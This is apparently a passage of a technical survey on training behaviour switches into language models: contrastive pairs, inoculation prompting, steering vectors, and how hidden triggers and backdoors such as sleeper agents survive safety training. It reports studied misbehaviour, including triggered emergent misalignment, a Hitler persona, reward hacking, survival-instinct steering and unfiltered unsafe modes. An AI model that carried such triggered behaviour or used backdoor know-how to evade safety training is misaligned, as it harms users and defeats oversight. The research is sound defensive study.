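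Anyone who receives an adapter can also choose its sign. Clark's adapter is meant to make a model more honest with one sign and less honest with the other, so publishing it to make models more honest also gives people a way to make them less honest.

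## When the switch controls the wrong thing or undesired behaviour leaks

Clark's honesty adapter changed nearly half of the answers that had nothing to do with honesty. Faults like this often begin in the training data. Contrastive pairs give examples of candour or honesty without defining it, so a control variable can come to represent any difference between the two sets of answers. The undesired behaviour in the pairs can also leak into the model's default behaviour.

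### What differs between the two halves

In the poem example, a candid answer goes through the weak lines, so it will usually be longer than a flattering one. It may also be cooler in tone and quote the poem more often. If one model wrote all the candid answers, many of them may open with the same phrase. Each of these differences helps to predict s. Pairing doesn't remove them, because it makes the prompts the same and these differences are in the answers.

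Suppose a developer has pairs for 1,000 poems, and the candid answer is the longer one in 900 of them. The developer trains with DPO and reverses the preference when s changes. A model could then learn to prefer the longer answer when s = 1 and the shorter one when s = 0, and it would rank 90% of the pairs correctly. By the formula in the first section, its lowest possible loss would be 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that ignores s. The model could therefore achieve more than half of the possible reduction in loss without learning anything about candour.

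SFT trains the model to reproduce whole answers, so s = 1 produces answers that are both long and candid. When a user asks for a one-sentence verdict, the model may give brief praise despite s = 1, because its training data had few short candid answers and many short flattering ones.

Developers often overlook such patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute several odd behaviours of released models to them. Companies assemble training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own formatting and phrasing. Models learn to associate the format with the behaviour. As a result, one model rejected true facts when the question came in a particular format. Murray and colleagues found miscalibrated behaviour in models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and built a tool that traces such failures to specific training data.

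### What matched pairs guarantee in theory

Researchers who study disentanglement ask when each of a model's internal coordinates will correspond to one factor in the data, such as candour or length. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

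Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), sketches the proof. Two or more independent factors can be mixed so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the new factors have exactly the same distribution as the old. Both sets then generate the same data, and a representation that separates one set must mix up the other.

A simple case has two factors, candour c and length l, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define

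u = (c + l)/√2 and v = (c − l)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and standard normal. A collection of answers looks the same whether c and l produced it or u and v did, so it provides no evidence for "candour" and "length" over the two mixtures.

Labels and pairs add some of the missing information. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019), by Shu and colleagues, distinguishes two properties that a control variable should have. For a variable s that is meant to control candour, they are:

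- Consistency: as long as s stays the same, candour stays the same, whatever else changes.
- Restrictiveness: changing s changes candour and nothing else.

Labelling a factor guarantees consistency if the model reproduces the distribution of the labelled data. So does match pairing, which uses pairs of examples that share the factor's value. To guarantee restrictiveness, the developer also needs labels or matched pairs for the remaining factors.

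For example, suppose answers are either candid or flattering and either long or short, with all four combinations equally common and each answer correctly labelled for candour. A generator could use s and a hidden coin flip h, writing a candid answer when s = 1 and a long answer when s and h differ. It would fit the data perfectly, because it would produce all four combinations equally often with correct labels. But if h stays fixed, flipping s changes the length as well as the candour.

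Contrastive pairs supply part of what is missing. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they match on topic, and the guarantee then implies that s should not change the topic. If the pairs also matched in length, the same would hold for length. This is a formal argument for the familiar advice to keep everything except the behaviour the same. Gandikota and colleagues followed that advice when they named the same race in both prompts of their age slider.

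Language data violate the assumptions behind these results. Locatello's theorem assumes a fixed number of independent factors, but nobody has a complete list of the ways two answers can differ, and candour, length and tone tend to be correlated in ordinary writing. Some factors may not be separable even in principle. For example, cutting the details from a criticism makes it shorter but also vaguer and arguably less candid. The guarantee for pairs also assumes that the model has matched the training distribution, but users send prompts from outside it. Developers can therefore use the theory to decide which pairs to collect, but not to prove that a trained switch works as intended.

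### Tests that would expose the confound

Suppose, after training, 20% of answers at s = 0 point out a real fault in the poem, compared with 80% at s = 1. Three further tests would show whether this 60-point gap is due to candour.

1. Match the lengths. Ask for exactly three sentences in both modes. If the gap is still 55 points, length explains little of it. If it drops to 10, most of the effect depended on having room to write.
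2. Change the topic. Use business plans or laboratory reports, where stock phrases about imagery and rhythm are useless.
3. Ask for the behaviour in another form. Have the model give a mark out of ten, or choose the better of two poems. The answer is then so short that length and tone cannot account for the difference.

The developer should also test prompts where s ought to make no difference. If the model answers "What is the capital of France?" in one line at s = 0 and in a paragraph at s = 1, the switch also controls length.

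An even stricter test reverses the correlation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly.

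Training on the confounded reviews lowered accuracy. Wichers and colleagues then added a sentence to each training prompt that stated the confound, for instance that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, and left it out at test time. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, so the model needed a description of the actual confound.

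A developer whose training pairs contain long candid answers and short flattering ones could try the same thing by stating the required length in every training prompt. But if the stated length nearly always reveals the mode, training puts less pressure on the model to use s, as the table in the first section shows, so some pairs would still need a short candid answer and a long flattering one.

### Triggered misalignment

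The undesired half of the data can affect far more than the behaviour it demonstrates. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code unasked and without warning the user also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, which they called emergent misalignment. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and counting the answers that a judge model classifies as misaligned.

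A trigger can keep most of this misalignment out of the default behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that when insecure code appeared in training only alongside a trigger, the model was misaligned mainly when the trigger was present. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a similar dataset with 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special sequence in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Their model also gave misaligned answers with the sequence and aligned ones otherwise.

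This is conditional training with the sequence as the control variable. It mostly kept the undesired behaviour out of the default mode, but the labelled mode misbehaved in many more ways than its training data showed. A developer who trains a mode to write insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, may get one that also gives harmful medical advice.

### Inoculation prompting

Often a developer wants no undesired mode at all, but has data that mixes good and bad behaviour. In October 2025, Tan et al. and Wichers et al. independently published tests of the same remedy, which they call inoculation prompting. They added an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then removed it when using the model.

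In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they gave one copy the system prompt "You always respond in Spanish." and the other a prompt about capitals. They then tested both copies on other questions, with a neutral system prompt that asked for concise answers.

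| Training prompt | English in capitals | Spanish in normal letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0% | 96% |

Each inoculated model mostly showed only the trait that its training prompt had not mentioned, although neither combination in the table occurred in the training data. But the result depends on the wording of the test prompt. When the prompt did not ask the first model to be concise, it wrote capitalised English only 35% of the time.

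In another experiment, which was closer to a trained switch, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without labels, GPT-4.1 learned to answer in Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues labelled only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French by default.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." on three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking (cheating on the measure of success instead of doing the task) and unpopular tastes in art and music. The prompt greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. But the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, which is leakage if the developer wanted such code to appear only with the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the prompt described malice in general and not the code.

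Inoculation works differently from the switches in earlier sections. When every example has the same label, the label carries no information about the answer, so the incentive calculated in the first section is zero. The label helps because the original model already responds to it. If that model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, the choice of language in a Spanish example adds 4.6 nats to the training loss. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90%, that falls to 0.1 nats, which leaves little loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general habits.

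Two of Tan and colleagues' results support this explanation. With insecure code, neither an arbitrary trigger in every system prompt nor a prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors prevented misalignment. In another experiment, they first trained Qwen to speak German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." The same prompt then worked as an inoculation against German, but it failed without that first stage. An arbitrary string like a magic token therefore needs contrasting examples, or some earlier training, before it can keep a behaviour from appearing by default.

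Besides the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues tested three settings: code that passes only the visible test, agreement with a user's arithmetic, and toxic replies on Reddit. A prompt usually worked better the more strongly it elicited the bad behaviour before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, except with a base model that did not follow the instructions at all. Harmful behaviour can be hard to elicit before training, however. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the original model refused.

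The effect of the prompt's wording is also hard to predict. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." was much more effective than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Even when a model doesn't show the undesired behaviour by default, it may not show the desired one either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* repeated the arithmetic setting with a test designed to prevent shortcuts, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user.

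### Adding clean examples

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, questioned how much of the effect comes from inoculation. Any fixed prompt makes training look different from later use, and a model may connect everything it learns to that prompt. They repeated seven earlier set-ups and added irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In some set-ups irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits, including desired ones, but in the Spanish and capitals set-up they made both traits generalise better. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences between set-ups may partly be noise.

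They also tried thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, which usually restored the desired trait but let more of the undesired one through.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) came closer to contrastive training. They assumed that a developer can identify a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the undesired one and made up 5% of the data in their main experiments. They repeated these examples until they accounted for 25% of training, and paired them with many different prompts, including some that explicitly rejected the undesired behaviour. They gave all the other examples the inoculation prompt.

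They tested six combinations of model and behaviour, such as technical vocabulary combined with harmful financial advice. Their method produced less leakage than labelling everything in all six, and on average it preserved more of the desired behaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) later compared several methods on a sports task. Leakage is measured from 0 to 1, and the three figures in each cell are for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models.

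| Training method | Leakage | Desired behaviour retained |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.89 / 0.77 / 0.43 | 90% / 95% / 50% |
| Same label on every example | 0.29 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 19% / 14% / 26% |
| Reworded labels | 0.65 / 0.22 / 0.56 | 72% / 23% / 45% |
| Clean examples under varied prompts | 0.14 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 96% / 77% / 49% |

Labelling everything removed most of the desired behaviour and did not reduce leakage in OLMo. Rewording the label had the mixed effect that Riché and Warncke described. The clean examples gave the lowest leakage for all three models and reduced the desired behaviour far less than a single label did.

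Leakage rose substantially when Dymkiewicz and colleagues put undesired answers among the clean examples, but putting clean answers under the undesired label had little effect on it. So a developer who is unsure about an answer should label it as undesired. The labelling errors in these experiments were random, though, and a real classifier might consistently miss the subtle cases. The researchers also constructed the clean and mixed answers themselves, so the experiments do not test how well anyone could find clean examples in real data.

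### Does the label contain the behaviour or hide it?

If a model shows no undesired behaviour when tested without the label, the behaviour may appear only with the label, or it could also appear in many situations that the usual test questions do not include.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers some of the best evidence for containment. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If training had only made the misalignment depend on the prompt, including it should have brought all of the misalignment back.

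According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its production reinforcement learning, and that it had started using the method to train Claude. The tests that measured this reduction did not include the inoculation prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues' own experiments favour the other explanation. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested them with harmless system prompts. Some of these prompts, including one that asked for a direct, honest assistant, produced substantial misalignment in the trained models, but not in the original model or one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Prompting* had already reported that "You write secure code." could bring the misalignment back. That paper's title originally described the method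 as one that "can suppress" traits, but the conference version has the weaker "can reduce trait expression".

In their most striking case, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared a formatting instruction, which acted as a trigger. When asked its name with that instruction present, the uninoculated model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They also trained ten copies with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, but with it the rate was close to 100%.

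Prompts that only resembled the label also triggered the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of answers from some copies and in none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered it. In contrast, a second inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

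Other common remedies can leave hidden triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, so that the code made up 20% of the data. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. When they instead trained the model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, which is very low but still ten times the rate without it. The first result is more concerning than the second, although Dubiński and colleagues present both as evidence that misalignment remains.

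A specially learned token does not solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) placed such a token, associated with quarantine, in several training prompts. A cue about quarantine later raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. Cues about a sandbox or a simulation also raised the score. Negated versions of the training prompt often did too, though this varied widely between runs.

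Both sets of results make sense if training connects the behaviour to a range of prompts around the label. A prompt containing "never" still shares most of its words with the original. When every training example has the label, the data don't show where that range ends. Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired negated and unrelated prompts with clean examples, and leakage fell even under kinds of prompts they had left out of training. So contrastive data can teach the model this boundary, at least in part. Si and colleagues trained their magic tokens with such data, and the model still behaved mostly safely when a random string replaced the tokens.

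The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. With that prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. The advantage also appeared with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

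Including the reasoning behind the answers also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" may work like a longer label by giving a harmless explanation for the behaviour.

With a declared switch, the developer intends the label to produce the undesired behaviour. The problem is that other inputs may produce it too. Testing only the exact label and an empty prompt would miss this. A better test would also include negated and partial versions of the label, its synonyms, and harmless prompts that resemble the training data in format or subject.

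### Who can set the switch

The same training data can produce a declared mode or a hidden backdoor. Tan and colleagues call their triggered model "backdoored", but their dataset would have been the same if they had announced the trigger and called the result an insecure-code mode. The two cases differ in who knows about the trigger and who can use it.

The best-known work on the hidden kind is *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They trained models to behave maliciously when a trigger was present. This behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Such persistence would be useful in a harmless mode that has to survive later updates, but it also means that a company should not assume another round of safety training will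 remove an unfiltered mode before release.

Removing a mode by editing the network may also be difficult, because there may be no separate component to delete. Dubiński and colleagues cite work on backdoors that switch a model's output language. In that work, the parts of the network that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle the language.

If a company does need the mode, it can try to make the label harder to imitate. In training, Dymkiewicz and colleagues paired undesired answers with an inoculation prompt and the correct password. Some clean answers had the same prompt with a wrong password or none. In all six set-ups, the prompt elicited far more of the undesired behaviour with the correct password than with any of nine wrong passwords or three altered versions of the correct one. The correct password also had much less effect under a neutral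 prompt.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a server could remove the password from unauthorised users' requests before the model reads them. This would put access control outside the model, as OWASP recommends. But it covers only direct use of the password, and the researchers did not search systematically for other prompts that might have the same effect.

A company that doesn't need the mode can weaken it instead. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the undesired answers under the label with clean ones, the behaviour under that label fell roughly in proportion. Replacing half, the most they tested, would still leave half of the behaviour, so the company would still need access control.

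Training with labels can also change how a model responds to requests that don't use them. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined, inoculation made the model more likely to produce the undesired behaviour when explicitly asked for it. One of those two also complied more often with harmful requests in general. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses such requests.

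A developer may worry that data from someone else contains a hidden switch, or backdoor. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt could weaken a backdoor without naming its trigger. Their prompt described an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. When they added this prompt to every training example, the trigger had much less effect on the trained model under ordinary system prompts. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger were much less effective. The developer needs to suspect a backdoor and have a rough idea of what it does, but does not need to know which examples are poisoned.

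Undesired behaviour is harder to find for people who receive only the finished model. Dubiński and colleagues note that someone who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and that trying every possible trigger may not be practical. If a developer publishes the labels and describes the data behind them, outsiders can at least test the declared modes and the prompts that resemble them.

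## How trained switches compare with steering vectors and discovered features

A developer must plan a trained switch in advance, because the model learns to respond to it during training. Post-hoc steering works on a finished model, and relies on its activations already having a direction that corresponds to the behaviour. Anyone who finds that direction can add it to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Some researchers find such directions with contrastive pairs, the same kind of data that a trained switch needs. Others split the activations into features without using labels, then search among those features.

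### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the pair-based method its best-known form, usually shortened to CAA. Each pair is a multiple-choice question with two answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They append the letter of one answer to the question, run the model, and record the residual stream at that letter in one chosen layer. Then they repeat this with the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

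v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a(x, y) is the activation after question x and answer y. When the model answers a new prompt, they add a multiple of v to the residual stream h at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αv

In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when α = 2 for the sycophancy vector, and warns about sugar, calories and fat when α = −2.

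Whatever the two halves of a pair share cancels out, and anything that varies with the behaviour stays in the steering vector, as when subtracting one weight change from another. The answer letters also cancel out if "A" marks the behaviour as often as "B" does.

A developer with 1,000 pairs of candid and flattering answers could use them to train a switch or to compute a steering vector. To train a switch, the developer adjusts the weights until the model, given a label, predicts the matching answers. CAA leaves the weights unchanged and measures how the activations differ when the model reads the two answers in each pair. It assumes, without testing, that shifting the activations toward one kind of answer will make the model write that kind.

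Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 13B Chat. These are the probabilities that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, averaged across 50 new questions with α = ±1.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt asking for it | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
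| Corrigibility (accepting changes by developers) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring small early rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The vector raised the probability more than the system prompt did for four of the seven behaviours, and the two together did best for five. But α did not control sycophancy on this test, since adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the score. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones follow system prompts much better, so the comparison with prompting is mainly of historical interest.

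The comparison with fine-tuning is more relevant. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same questions, once towards each behaviour and once away from it. They then had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers on a scale up to 10. The ratings roughly show how far each method moved the model between its two settings.

| Behaviour | Difference between the two fine-tuned copies | Difference between adding and subtracting the vector |
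|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 3.46 | 0.36 |
| Corrigibility | 4.89 | 2.40 |
| Hallucination | 1.16 | 1.24 |
| Preferring small early rewards | 2.58 | 4.18 |
| Survival instinct | 8.86 | 1.38 |
| Sycophancy | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.02 |

On average, fine-tuning shifted the model's behaviour about twice as much as the vector did (3.05 points against 1.51), though the vector did better on three behaviours. Fine-tuning for sycophancy taught the model which letter to pick in multiple-choice questions but had no useful effect on its open-ended answers. Neither method was at its best, since Panickssery and colleagues did not tune the fine-tuning settings and used only one strength for the vector. The fine-tuned models were also two separate copies, not one model controlled by a label.

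Computing a steering vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. A vector computed from the base version of Llama 2 also worked on the chat version, particularly in layers 10 to 15, so in this case the direction remained effective after a large amount of further training.

Panickssery and colleagues conclude that steering hardly affects general ability, but their test makes part of the loss easy to miss. They reduced MMLU questions to two options, so random guessing scores 0.50. The 13B model scored 0.63 without steering and 0.57 with the hallucination vector subtracted, so it lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Adding the vectors did less harm, with scores between 0.59 and 0.65.

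According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a major limitation of CAA is that it adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present. Suppose we measure positions along the steering vector v so that activations for flattering answers average 0 and those for candid answers average 1. Adding half the vector moves an activation at 0.1 to 0.6, but moves one at 0.9 to 1.4, past the candid average. One remedy is to measure the current position c and add (t − c)v, so that every activation ends at the same target t. A trained switch does not need this correction, because the network can learn how much change each prompt requires.

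### What happens to the text

Multiple-choice questions show little about the quality of steered text. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) used CAA to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. It tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and computed each vector from 100 contrastive pairs of texts.

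Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability in all the models. Without control, the smallest Llama model's news summaries averaged −0.08 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. A prompt asking for optimism raised the average to 0.27. The steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

Stronger steering damaged the text. Beyond a strength of about 2, models began to invent facts that fitted the requested attribute, such as good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated more steering but also gained more from prompting. In their abstract, Braun and colleagues describe prompting as the weaker form of control. In their results, however, the two methods were about equal on larger models, and prompting had almost no effect on quality.

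Combining the vector with a matching prompt worked best. With both, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of 1.5. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the vector at tokens where the activation was already further along the vector's direction than the average target example. This cruder version of the correction for c reduced the damage, but it also reduced the control.

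Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached 2, and by then the text was degenerating into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Fine-tuning does not have this problem, since the unfiltered magic token of Si and colleagues produced full unsafe answers to most test prompts. A trained switch can therefore produce coherent text that is hard to get from the original model, whereas steering is limited to what the model will already write. Braun and colleagues did not themselves compare steering with fine-tuning.

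Steering can also fail by changing how a model classifies a text without changing what it writes, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scaled each so that a coefficient of 1 corresponds to the distance between the average examples with and without the behaviour.

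For the first measure, the model reads a transcript without the behaviour and answers YES or NO to whether the behaviour is present. If D is the probability of YES minus the probability of NO, the effect is

(D steered − D without) / (D with − D without)

where "with" and "without" refer to unsteered transcripts that do or don't show the behaviour. Suppose D is −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones. If steering raises an honest transcript to −0.2, the effect is 0.5, or half the distance. For the second measure, the steered model writes its own reply, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the reply from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and again for coherence.

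On real conversations unlike the training data, the difference-of-means vector for high stakes had an effect of 1.34 on the YES-or-NO answer at a coefficient of 2, but the score for the behaviour in written replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For deception, the written score moved by at most 1.4 points on either of two outside test sets. The written score rose steadily over a wide range only for high stakes on prompts like those in training, from 2.46 at a coefficient of −2 to 7.54 at 2.

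The difference-of-means vector changed sycophancy abruptly rather than gradually. On arithmetic questions where a professor states a wrong answer, it left behaviour almost unchanged at a strength of 0.5, with coherence at 9.21. At 1, the sycophancy score jumped to 9.42, but coherence fell to 4.17. At 2, coherence was 1.00, the lowest possible score. The model's YES-or-NO answer became less sycophantic at the same setting where its replies became most sycophantic.

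These results come from one fairly small model, with 24 replies per setting and a judge that Bajwa and Poesio did not check against human judgements. They steered only prompts that did not show the behaviour, so the study does not cover suppressing a behaviour that is present, which is the more common safety use. Their sycophancy data consisted of short template replies that differed mostly in the last word. Averaging activations over the whole reply diluted that difference, so better pairs might have given a better vector.

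### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The concepts come from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion parameters, and the tests cover two layers in each model. A typical task is to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge while it answers an unrelated request.

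For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and 72 ordinary answers served as the contrast. A judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores 0, so an incoherent answer scores 0 even if it contains the concept. For every steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half.

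They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text, and measured this with AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a low-rank edit of activations | 0.741 | – |
| SFT of all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
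| LoRA adapter | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means, as in CAA | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Same, with the feature chosen by labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored highest, with about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one. Its lead was greater on the larger model, where ReFT-r1 did no better than on the smaller one. Every steering method made the model follow instructions less well as the steering strength increased.

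The detection and steering columns have little to do with each other. A linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than nearly every other method. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best recognised the concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best detector of a behaviour was often not the best direction for producing it. The model's later layers may barely use a direction that separates two sets of texts.

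Difference of means may have scored low partly because of the data. GPT-4o-mini generated the answers with the concept, while Gemma generated those without it, in response to different instructions. The averaged difference therefore also includes the difference between the two models' writing, which would have cancelled out if one model had generated matched pairs.

AxBench's ranking is also limited evidence about trained switches. Its fine-tuned models learned only from answers containing the concept, without labels or opposite examples, so each had a single behaviour. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model goes back to normal when someone turns the concept off, which steering achieves by setting α to zero. Because prompting did well, a developer who wants a behaviour that a sentence can describe should test whether an ordinary instruction is enough before training a switch or steering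 the model.

### Training the vector

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the averaged vector, although both add a single direction to the residual stream. Wu and colleagues trained the ReFT-r1 direction by gradient descent to detect the concept and make the right answers more likely. Much of CAA's weakness therefore seems to come from averaging rather than from steering itself.

Preference pairs allow a more direct version of this. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained a vector v with a loss close to that of DPO. For each pair they draw a sign d, which is 1 or −1, and add d·v to the activations:

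loss = −ln σ( dβ·ln[π_dv(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − dβ·ln[π_dv(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π_dv is the model with the vector added and π₀ is the model without it. When d = 1, the loss falls if the vector makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻. When d = −1, the preference reverses. Gallego's training uses two system prompts to reverse the preference in the same way, so the vector is effectively a trained switch. Its sign is the control variable, and only its entries are trained. For a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, that means 4,096 trained numbers, compared with 8.4 million for the rank-8 adapter in an earlier example.

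*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by several of the researchers behind AxBench, used a similar two-way preference loss without a reference model. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the method beat steering methods trained on the ordinary language-modelling loss and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting. When used to suppress a concept, the trained vectors also withstood jailbreak prompts that overcame a plain instruction to avoid it. These results change the AxBench ranking but do not put steering clearly ahead of prompting.

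Developers can also train the network to respond to steering vectors. Madsen and colleagues improved steering in Steerling-8B this way, by injecting concept vectors during further training. Methods therefore range from steering vectors made by averaging activations, with no training, to trained switches, for which the developer trains the network's weights to respond to a label. In between, a developer can train only the vector, or train the network to use a given vector.

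### Steering through the output

An operator can also scale the effect of a system prompt without touching the activations. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice for each token, with opposite system prompts s₁ and s₀, and combines the two sets of probabilities:

p(y) ∝ p(y|s₁) · [p(y|s₁)/p(y|s₀)]^α

At α = 0, this gives the ordinary answer under s₁. Suppose the candid prompt gives "Not yet" a probability of 60% and the flattering prompt gives it 20%, and "Absolutely" has the remaining probability in each case. At α = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for "Not yet" and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for "Absolutely", so the probability of "Not yet" rises to 90%.

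*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a single piece of context, such as a description of the user, by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The method needs no training data and no access to the model beyond its token probabilities. However, it roughly doubles the computation for every token, and it can only amplify differences that the context already makes to the predictions, including accidental ones such as a preference for longer answers.

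### Thinking speed as a shared test case

Step-by-step reasoning is one behaviour that researchers have controlled both ways. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that a reasoning model's shortest chains of thought tend to begin with "To" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing a seven-billion-parameter model to begin with "To" shortened its answers by a factor of 5.4, and the model kept 60% of its accuracy.

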